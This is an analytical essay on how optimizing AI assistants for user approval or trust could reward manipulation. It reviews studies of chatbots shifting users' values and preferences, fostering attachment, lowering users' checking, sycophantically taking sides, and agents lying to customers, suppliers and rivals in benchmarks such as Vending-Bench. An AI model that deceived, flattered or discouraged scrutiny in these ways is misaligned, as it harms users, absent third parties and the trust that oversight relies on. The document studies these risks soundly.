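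Influencing a user can raise an AI's total rating even when the user never approves of the influence. In one of the paper's examples, an unchanged user rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while a changed user rates them at 25 and 20. Both prefer being left alone, but the changed user rates everything higher. Over three steps, an AI that influences the user twice and then stops gets a total rating of 45, compared with 15 if it never influences the user. A user who has become lonelier, and therefore more grateful for any company, might fit this pattern.

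Carroll and colleagues argue that higher ratings from Bob after he becomes a conspiracy theorist don't establish that the change was good for him. That conclusion assumes that a rating of 100 means the same thing from both versions of Bob, and nothing in how a company collects ratings guarantees this. Natural Bob also can't protect himself by exaggerating how much he dislikes conspiracies, because convinced Bob could then exaggerate how much he likes them, and neither would have a reason to stop.

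### Teaching, counsel and manipulation

Not all influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, and rates a nudge at −100. After working out, she feels energized, rates further nudges at +100 and is glad she got the first one. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of what happened to Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so a training objective that used only the ratings would have to treat them alike.

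Asking the user's permission doesn't separate them either. Bob and Diana would both refuse beforehand, and both would approve afterwards.

The problem is also unsolved outside this model. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews attempts to distinguish manipulating people from giving them good counsel, and concludes that none is very promising. Byrnes suggests that people intuitively trace an action back to the will that started it. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the press seems to come from their will and not yours. This intuition works for the button, but it treats a person's will as uncaused. Everyone's deepest wants depend on their biology and surroundings, and the more precisely an AI could predict those effects, the less use it would have for the distinction.

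People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like the result and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes points out that there is a book called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but not one called *How to Manipulate People into Liking You and Furthering Your Agenda*.

One proposal Byrnes rejects would penalize an AI for changing someone's wants from what they would have been if it had done nothing. This would discourage the AI from telling people facts, since facts can change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues use the same do-nothing comparison to define influence, but they don't treat all influence as wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a milder restriction, a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline.

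Another proposal is to compare the change with what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. But reflection may have no definite end point, and Byrnes sees no way to train an AI to aim for it.

The most relevant proposal for chatbots is an AI that informs people without aiming at any particular change in what they want. Byrnes objects that a good teacher does aim at a change, because explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. This is a fair objection to banning such aims completely. But a teacher can check whether pupils understand fractions. Rewarding an assistant for trust would favour whichever changes made users more trusting, and nobody would need to check whether they understood anything better. That process could produce Diana's trainer as well as Bob's recommender, so someone outside it needs to judge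 the results.

People could make that judgement by looking at each kind of influence and saying whether it is good. Byrnes doubts that this would restrain a powerful AI with goals of its own, since the AI could gradually shift people's standards too. He is writing about hypothetical future systems that work like brains, and he declines to comment on language models. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which changes are legitimate.

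### What weeks of conversation have changed

The earliest evidence on preference change comes from simulated recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and others used simulated users to learn how preferences develop, inferring each user's current preferences from their history. Simulated users change only in the ways programmers specify, so these simulations can't show how easily real people change. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

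Researchers have since studied real people using chatbots, sometimes for weeks. Even a single session can apparently have effects that last at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to read short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rate their immorality on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below.

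Among the 47 people who came back 14 to 16 days later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had ratings that it had tried to raise, and these averaged 3.2, 4.4 and 4.7 at the same three points. Ratings of the other scenarios hardly moved. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further change after the first session was not statistically significant. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent.

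Regression to the mean may explain part of this. Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people repeat a questionnaire, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction. The average for the other scenarios could hide this effect, because falls in high ratings would cancel rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample is small, and a chatbot that sometimes pushed ratings away from the middle would have been a better test.

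Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people were unaware of the influence, although equal ratings don't prove that. Either way, a company that used those ratings for training would have seen no difference between a chatbot that changed people's moral judgements and one that didn't.

Broad values may recover faster than judgements about particular cases. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing their second piece of advice, some talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the others read a fixed AI-written response. Talking with a chatbot shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns, but only temporarily.

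Temporary effects can still add up if people talk to the assistant often, but only to a point. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded each week, the user described at the start of this section would level off about 6 points from their original opinion instead of moving 31 points in the first year. Estimates of slow influence therefore depend heavily on how quickly each small effect fades, and two weeks of follow-up after one session isn't enough to determine that.

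*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people through a month of regular use. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B using a *steering vector*, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In one group, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

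People enjoyed the warm versions less over time. On a 100-point scale, they initially rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet they felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this gap widened over the month. Their sense of being understood declined over the same period. Warm versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, and users came to see them as more like a friend than a tool. The month of use had no discernible benefit for users' psychological or social health.

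Ratings after each conversation would fall as users came to like the conversations less, so a longer horizon would reduce that part of the reward, much as in the example where influence stops being worthwhile after 15 steps. But a reward for return visits depends on whether people want to come back, and by these measures wanting increased even as liking fell. The trial can't confirm that attached users would return more often, because it set everyone's schedule. Much of the increase in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

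Users enjoyed moderately warm versions most and became most attached to them. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period. The typical 2025 model was slightly warmer than the unmodified Llama. Selection for user approval would produce this trend, though companies may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

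Ordinary ChatGPT can shift users' preferences without any steering. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal matters. Their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

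The same paper includes experiments with five-minute chats, whose results are easier to misread. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had shared an emotional experience with an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a human stranger. But between 63 and 70 per cent of participants had preferred the AI beforehand, so most of the gap seems to come from people who became keener on humans after talking to one. Regularly talking to people might undo some of the effect of regularly talking to AI, for users who still do both.

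Shi and colleagues took their second measurement at the end of the 28 days, so it doesn't show whether the shift would outlast the daily conversations. It is also unclear how many participants would object to the shift. Someone who now prefers to discuss a divorce with ChatGPT may have found a patient listener, or may have stopped calling a friend, and could be equally satisfied in either case.

None of these researchers trained a chatbot on its users' reactions to see whether it would learn to change what those users believe or want. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade users, and Kirk and colleagues set the warmth of theirs directly. OpenAI does train ChatGPT partly on user feedback, but the 28-day study compared conversation topics, not training methods, so it can't show whether that feedback contributed to the shift.

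## Influence that weakens the user's ability to notice it

Someone who starts taking their marriage problems to ChatGPT and stops calling a friend loses a person who might have told them its advice was bad. Influence like this changes what the user wants and also lowers p, the chance that they catch a deception and withdraw trust.

Most of the earlier calculations kept p fixed, but p probably falls as trust grows, because people check less when they expect to find nothing wrong. They then catch fewer deceptions, which gives them more reason to trust the assistant. This feedback requires no effort from the assistant, and it does no harm if the assistant is honest.

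Checking takes time, so a user who has checked forty answers and found them all correct can reasonably check the next one less carefully. But users can also find no errors because they have stopped looking, and to them this feels the same as finding none because the answers were correct.

### A shrinking chance of detection

Suppose an assistant deceives a user in every session, and the user has a 5 per cent chance of catching it each time. The chance of catching nothing in 50 sessions is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Now suppose that the chance starts at 5 per cent but shrinks by a fifth after every session in which the user finds nothing, to 4 per cent, then 3.2 per cent and so on. The chance of catching nothing is then

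(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.032) × …

which comes to about 78 per cent after 50 sessions. These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on how fast the user relaxes.

| Fall in the chance of detection after each session | Users who have caught nothing after 50 sessions | Users who never catch anything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% |
| 2% | 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 39% | 36% |
| 20% | 78% | 78% |

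The last column shows that some lies may never be discovered. If the chance of detection is fixed, every user who stays long enough finds out, but if it keeps shrinking by the same fraction, some users never do. A longer horizon adds no penalty for deceiving those users.

A clean record also becomes weaker evidence of honesty as the user checks less. Take a user who at first thinks it equally likely that the assistant is honest or that it deceives them every time. If they keep checking at the same rate and catch nothing in 50 sessions, they can reasonably lower their estimate that it is deceptive to about 7 per cent. If they instead check a fifth less each session, the same record justifies lowering it only to about 44 per cent. A user who doesn't realize how much less they are checking will trust the assistant far more than the record justifies.

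With the earlier discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 10 per cent and one session a week, deceiving the user every week earns a reward of about 18 if the chance of detection stays at 5 per cent and about 86 if it shrinks by a fifth each week, compared with 100 for honesty. Even in the second case, steady deception earns less than honesty because most of the risk comes in the first few weeks. As with the earlier user who relaxed after a year, the assistant does better by waiting for the chance of detection to fall. If it is honest for 18 weeks and deceives the user from then on, it earns about 108.

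### Fewer second opinions

The most direct way to check an answer is to ask someone else or look it up, but few people seem to do this with chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 cross-checked what the chatbot told them, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

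A low rate of checking isn't enough to show that excessive trust caused it. Only 30 of the 63 followed the chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for the other sources, and people's trust in the information varied little across types of source. Some users may have skipped the check because they never planned to act on the answer.

McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), written for Penn State University, summarizes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied people's opportunity to check a chatbot's claims. According to a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the researchers told 477 American adults that they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, built on ChatGPT's technology, but gave them all the same prepared dialogue, which contained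 false health claims.

One version of Aida made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. The other did none of this. People found the chatty version less cold and mechanical, and this was associated with greater trust in its answers, including the false ones. They didn't think it was more accurate or objective.

Some participants had no way to check Aida's claims, and some saw a "verify this information" button that didn't work. A third group had to use a working button, and a fourth group of 122 could choose whether to use it. Half of the fourth group (61) did. Those who checked found the information much less credible and trusted Aida less, while participants with the broken button trusted Aida almost as much as those with no button.

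So checking can interrupt the feedback, at least when the assistant is wrong, but many people won't check even when it takes one click. The experiment shows that a friendly style raises trust and that checking lowers it, but not that people check less because they trust more, which is the other half of the feedback. It was also a single scripted session, so it couldn't show whether the 61 people who checked would still do so after fifty sessions.

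### Losing the skill to check

Someone who can judge an answer themselves has less need for a second opinion. A programmer who has written database code for years may see that the assistant's version will fail, but may lose that ability after two years of accepting the assistant's code. A user who reads every answer but recognizes only one error in ten catches as many errors as an expert who reads one answer in ten. The expert can start reading more carefully after the first suspicious result, but the other user has to relearn the subject before more careful reading would help.

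People can lose a skill and still be able to notice when they are being misled. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS can still tell when they have arrived at the wrong house. The star navigation example comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The study counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

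Sharma and colleagues define this problem but don't measure it. Their data consist of separate conversations, and measuring it would require testing the same people without the assistant before and after months of use.

### Asking the assistant about itself

When users become suspicious, the quickest check is to ask the assistant whether it is sure or have it review its own work. This catches some honest mistakes, but it does not protect users from an assistant that was rewarded in training for reassuring people.

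An experiment on scams shows how well reassurance can work. In romance-baiting, criminals befriend people by text message over weeks or months, then steer them into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people text two new acquaintances for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day each. Participants believed both were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, running mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that delayed its replies, made small typing errors and had instructions to deny being an AI.

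On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants complied with 46 per cent of the AI's requests and 18 per cent of the humans'. They also reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

Some participants had doubts. One found the AI's answers suspiciously kind and asked whether it was using AI to write them. It replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough to allay suspicion.

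Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations contained usable clues. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know the answer. But participants had noticed some of the clues during the week and accepted an innocent explanation.

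The comparison between the AI and the humans is less reliable. The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the staff lacked a professional scammer's experience. The agent was also a stranger posing as a human, and its prompt was written to deceive, whereas a chatbot's users know they are talking to an AI. What happened to people's doubts does carry over to ordinary assistants. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent's instructions to three leading models. They asked each model 100 times, in five wordings, whether it was an AI, and none ever admitted it.

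### Fewer people who might object

Friends and relatives can notice a change that the user can't, because they remember what the user was like a year ago. Doctors and therapists can recognize bad advice. A user who drifts away from these people loses both checks, and may still lack them after the habit that caused the drift has ended.

Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in some of the 3,850 conversations they examined in which people relied heavily on Claude. Roughly a quarter of these users seemed to have no working support from other people. Some dismissed the alternatives, writing that therapy "never fixed it for six years" or that family "wouldn't be helpful".

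These conversations don't show that Claude drove anyone away from other people. Some users avoided others even though Claude recommended turning to them, and people without support have more reason to turn to a chatbot. Most of the heavy users still had some human support. Even if users were lonely before they turned to Claude, its influence is just as hard to detect, because nobody else hears the advice.

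*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes more extreme cases. A Stanford-led team read the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots appeared to feed delusions over long exchanges, particularly once users had grown emotionally close to them. Because the team chose only people who reported harm, the logs can't show how common such cases are or how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

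An assistant can also lower a user's opinion of someone who disagrees with it, even while the user is still listening to that person. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who consulted an AI system for a second opinion. People found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, but when it disagreed, they saw the doctor as lazier and the medical question as less certain.

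Sometimes the assistant will be right and the doctor wrong, and then the patient should listen to the assistant. But a patient who can't tell which of them is right may trust the doctor less either way. If the assistant later gives bad advice, the patient will take the doctor's objection less seriously.

### How much trust lowers scrutiny

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) is a benchmark that measures the link between trust and successful lying. It tested 18 models as customer-service agents with simulated customers in 112 cases, such as refund requests and insurance claims. Before each case, the model had to say what the customer was entitled to, with nobody to serve and nothing at stake. The researchers scored only the cases in which the customer was owed something and the model knew it, so ignorance can't explain the false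 claims.

The agent then received a private note giving it a reason to refuse. In the refund cases, for example, the note said refunds to a customer's card counted against the agent's record. It never mentioned lying. Without such a note, the models with reported figures made false claims in at most 2.1 per cent of cases.

Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played a customer whose trust in the agent started at 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages for the 11 models that lied in at least a fifth of cases when trust was low.

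| Customer's starting trust | Cases in which the agent lied | Lies the customer detected | Lies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 38% | 72% | 18% |
| High | about 38% | 32% | 58% |

In most cases, a lie counted as successful if the customer missed it and didn't get what they were owed. The models lied equally often to both kinds of customer, so counting lies alone would have shown no difference, but successful lies rose from roughly 7 in every 100 cases to 22.

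The researchers wrote the customers' behaviour into their instructions, so this result isn't a discovery about how people behave. Trusting customers were told that they "generally take the agent at its word", and suspicious customers were told that they often look up the policy. Both could use the same tools to check, so the result shows how much protection disappears when a customer who could check doesn't. The agents never saw the trust score, which may be why they didn't lie more to trusting customers.

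However, customers in the benchmark who started with more trust lost more of it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trust fell by an average of 0.20 from the low starting point and 0.64 from the high one. If people react like this, greater trust makes a lie harder to catch but also increases the trust lost when someone catches it, which could restore some of the deterrent against lying.

Again, much of this comes from the design. A customer who detected a lie lost 0.10 plus 0.45 times their current trust, so customers with more trust lost more under this rule. A customer who started at 0.20 also had only 0.20 to lose, and when the researchers explicitly told the agents to lie, that trust fell to zero with 13 of the 18 models. Trust could also fall without a lie. GPT-5.5 never lied under the business incentive, yet customers who began with high trust ended about 0.10 lower.

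Multiplying the chance of detection by the size of the loss gives a rough idea of which effect is stronger. A lie lowers expected trust by about 0.14 at the low starting point (0.72 × 0.19) and about 0.15 at the high one (0.32 × 0.48), so the two effects nearly cancel in this simulation. With real people, either effect could be stronger, depending on whether a betrayed user leaves in anger or finds a reason to stay, as the participants who accepted the forgetful texter's excuse did.

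There is some evidence that people miss hidden motives, but little evidence that trust is the reason. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. One agent tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

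In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the second agent and 41.5 per cent with the third, compared with 12.8 per cent with the helpful agent. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative agents. The figure for the helpful agent in those scenarios is uncertain because the paper gives 35.8 per cent in its abstract and 28.3 per cent in its results.

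Most people still called the manipulative agents helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4 per cent said this about the second agent and 87.1 per cent about the helpful one. Few mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but the researchers didn't ask about this directly, so some may have noticed and not said so.

The psychological tactics did little to change people's choices, but they seem to have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 per cent of people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who talked to the agent without them. A reward that fell whenever users noticed such signs would therefore favour the agent without tactics, even though it did about as much harm.

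Sabour and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more tended to make worse financial choices, and that in the emotional scenarios harmful switches became more common as the session went on. Both results fit the idea that people scrutinize AI less as they trust and use it more. Neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09 and p = 0.06), and the decisions had no real consequences.

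### When users hand over their judgment

Real conversations show what happens when people stop checking altogether. Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

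Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software, where a program that crashes gives the user an independent check.

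In the conversations that could distort beliefs, users rarely tested what Claude told them against reality. They usually asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew during the conversation. People who asked Claude for moral verdicts on a partner or relative also seldom pushed back. These problems were more common when users showed signs of relying heavily on Claude or treating it as an authority. This fits the feedback between trust and checking, but each record covers a single conversation, so the records can't show whether any one person checked less over months of use.

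The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Among users who showed signs of actual harm, those who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but those who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, gave far fewer. Many of the latter expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

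As the argument about perceived trust predicts, users gave conversations low ratings when they recognized the harm and high ratings when they didn't. The evidence is limited because people choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Even when Claude confirmed a false belief, its training may not have encouraged it to.

### Whether training would teach an assistant to lower scrutiny

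People plausibly check an assistant's work less as they come to trust it, and so miss more. No experiment has directly tested whether an assistant optimized for user trust would learn to *cause* this drop in checking.

This kind of influence could arise through the same unplanned selection as other deceptions. Suppose an assistant sometimes ends an answer with "you don't need to look this up" and sometimes with a link to its source. If some of its answers are wrong, users who follow the link will catch more errors and leave more often. Training on return visits would then make the assistant discourage checking more often.

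The same reward could have the opposite effect on an assistant that is usually right. Users who follow a link and find that it supports the answer may trust the assistant more, so training could favour showing sources. Liao and Sundar tested checking only on false information, so we don't know from their study how much trust a successful check would add. An assistant might also learn to offer links only for answers that hold up, in which case the links would reassure users without helping them find its errors.

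The available training evidence is mixed. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, and the reward model chose among them. Its choices barely changed how often replies took over the user's judgment. That counts against the idea that ordinary training strongly rewards such replies, but it also means this reward model did little to discourage them. The test covered only single replies, so it couldn't detect a benefit that arrives months later, when the user has stopped checking.

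In a small training experiment in the August 2026 benchmark, rewarding Llama-3.1-8B for outcomes that favoured the company didn't clearly make it lie more. However, the model rarely achieved such outcomes to begin with, so it had few successes to learn from. Rewarding it for giving customers what they were owed cut lying from 51 to 40 per cent of cases.

In another version, the researchers trained the model on dialogues selected by whether a judge had found a lie. In conversations without a business incentive, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41 to 77 per cent when the selection favoured lying, and to 76 per cent when it favoured honesty. The model didn't clearly lie more often in either case. Because both selections had the same effect, the researchers attribute it to training on these dialogues rather than to what the reward favoured. Training can thus make lies more successful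 without making them more frequent. However, none of these runs rewarded the model for a customer's trust, and the researchers wrote the rules that determined how willing the simulated customer was to check.

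## Deception whose costs fall on other people

The agent in that benchmark worked for the company, not the customers, and the company gained whenever a customer went without a refund. If the company had rated the agent, it could have read every lie in the transcripts and still rated it highly. More careful checking can protect users from deception aimed at them, but it doesn't protect a customer, a supplier or an estranged sister who has no say in the rating.

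### A lie the user likes

Suppose an assistant is selling its user's old van and falsely tells the buyer that the gearbox is new. The buyer pays $1,000 more than they otherwise would, skips an inspection, and loses another $2,000 when the van breaks down. The user gains $1,000 and the buyer loses $3,000, so together they are $2,000 worse off. A reward based on the user's satisfaction counts only the user's $1,000 gain.

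The user has no reason to withdraw trust, even if they notice the lie at once and know who told it. So p is zero in the earlier formula, and lying earns more than honesty at every horizon. A tool that showed the user every false sentence would leave the reward at +10, or raise it if the user admired the sales technique. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that made one such sale a week would collect an extra 1,000 in total reward while buyers lost 3,000.

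The plainest example is an assistant lying to outsiders on the user's behalf, as in the van sale. An assistant can also side with the user against someone absent, such as a partner whose account of an argument it never hears. Or it can help the user spread a cost so thinly that few people object. If a misleading product description makes 100,000 buyers overpay by 50 cents each, they lose $50,000 in total, but few would spend ten minutes complaining.

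### Lying to outsiders for the user

People often don't tell profitable lies, partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to a machine removes that restraint. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

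About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. That share fell to about 75 per cent among people who had to write the program's rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 50 per cent among those who picked a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and about 15 per cent among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The last figure depends on a strict definition that counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as a cheat. Still, the less people had to spell out the lie, the more often they asked for one. Telling an assistant to "get me the best price" is much more like setting the dial than writing the rules.

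The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to human agents and four language models. The human agents earned more if they followed their instructions, yet they carried out only about 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating. Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each 98 per cent.

In a second task, cheating reduced a real donation to the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the charity. When people asked their agent to declare nothing, machine agents did so 61 per cent of the time and human agents 26 per cent. Both declared the full income in 35 per cent of these cases, but most of the human agents who cheated hid only part of the money.

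These are old models, and nobody had trained them on the results of the task. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings, which GPT-4 responded to much more readily than the three newer models did. They suggest the difference may arise because developers optimized the newer models more strongly to please users. That would fit the argument here, but it is a guess based on four models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message.

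Tests of commercial agents show that much newer models also deceive outsiders. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model's score is its bank balance after one simulated year. A supplier's loss can lower that score only if the supplier reacts, for instance by refusing to deliver again.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and had written this down as a policy. Each model started with $500 and finished with an average of between $9,235 and $14,428, so an owner who looked only at the balance would have been happy with any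 of them.

Rivals fared no better in an earlier test where several models ran competing vending machines. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to use against suppliers and broke 11 truces with other sellers. The GPT model in the test broke two truces, and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one.

GPT-6 Sol earned the most of the three models in September, but deception may not be the reason, since Opus 5.5 also deceived suppliers and earned the least. Newer models do not always behave worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. It also performed worse as a business. Its greater honesty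 may not be the reason, since at its highest effort setting it also used about five times as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor, and so had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

The vending tests evaluate finished models rather than train them. They show what current agents will do for an owner who wants money, but not whether training agents on the owner's satisfaction would make them do more of it.

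### Taking sides against someone who isn't there

Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel describes it from one side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models accept that side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In every post they chose, readers had blamed the writer. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, which included lying about when the user had sent some documents and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work.

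The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

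Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, by agreeing or disagreeing that they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table compares people whose adviser took their side with people whose adviser didn't.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
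|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person involved. Among those whose adviser had disagreed with them, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose adviser had agreed.

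The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants often called the agreeable adviser objective or fair. In the live chat, they were 13 per cent more inclined to consult it again, but the people who didn't get an apology gave no ratings.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The unflattering GPT-4o was also harsh, since it had to treat even reasonable behaviour as morally unacceptable. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they went on to do, and didn't contact the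 other people involved. It is reasonable to infer from these results that flattering the user harms someone else, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Unlike the van's owner, a user who gets this kind of advice also loses something, and doesn't know it. The user will notice if a friendship ends, but the adviser, by calling the friend unreasonable, has given the user someone else to blame.

### Costs too thin for anyone to object to

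A supplier who is lied to at least has a reason to investigate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to whole audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who said what they thought of each version and chose one.

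The simplest method trained the model to produce the version the majority chose and discarded the other. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn which parts had worked. GPT-4o then checked for problems in what the models wrote about items they hadn't seen in training. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second method.

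| Problem flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
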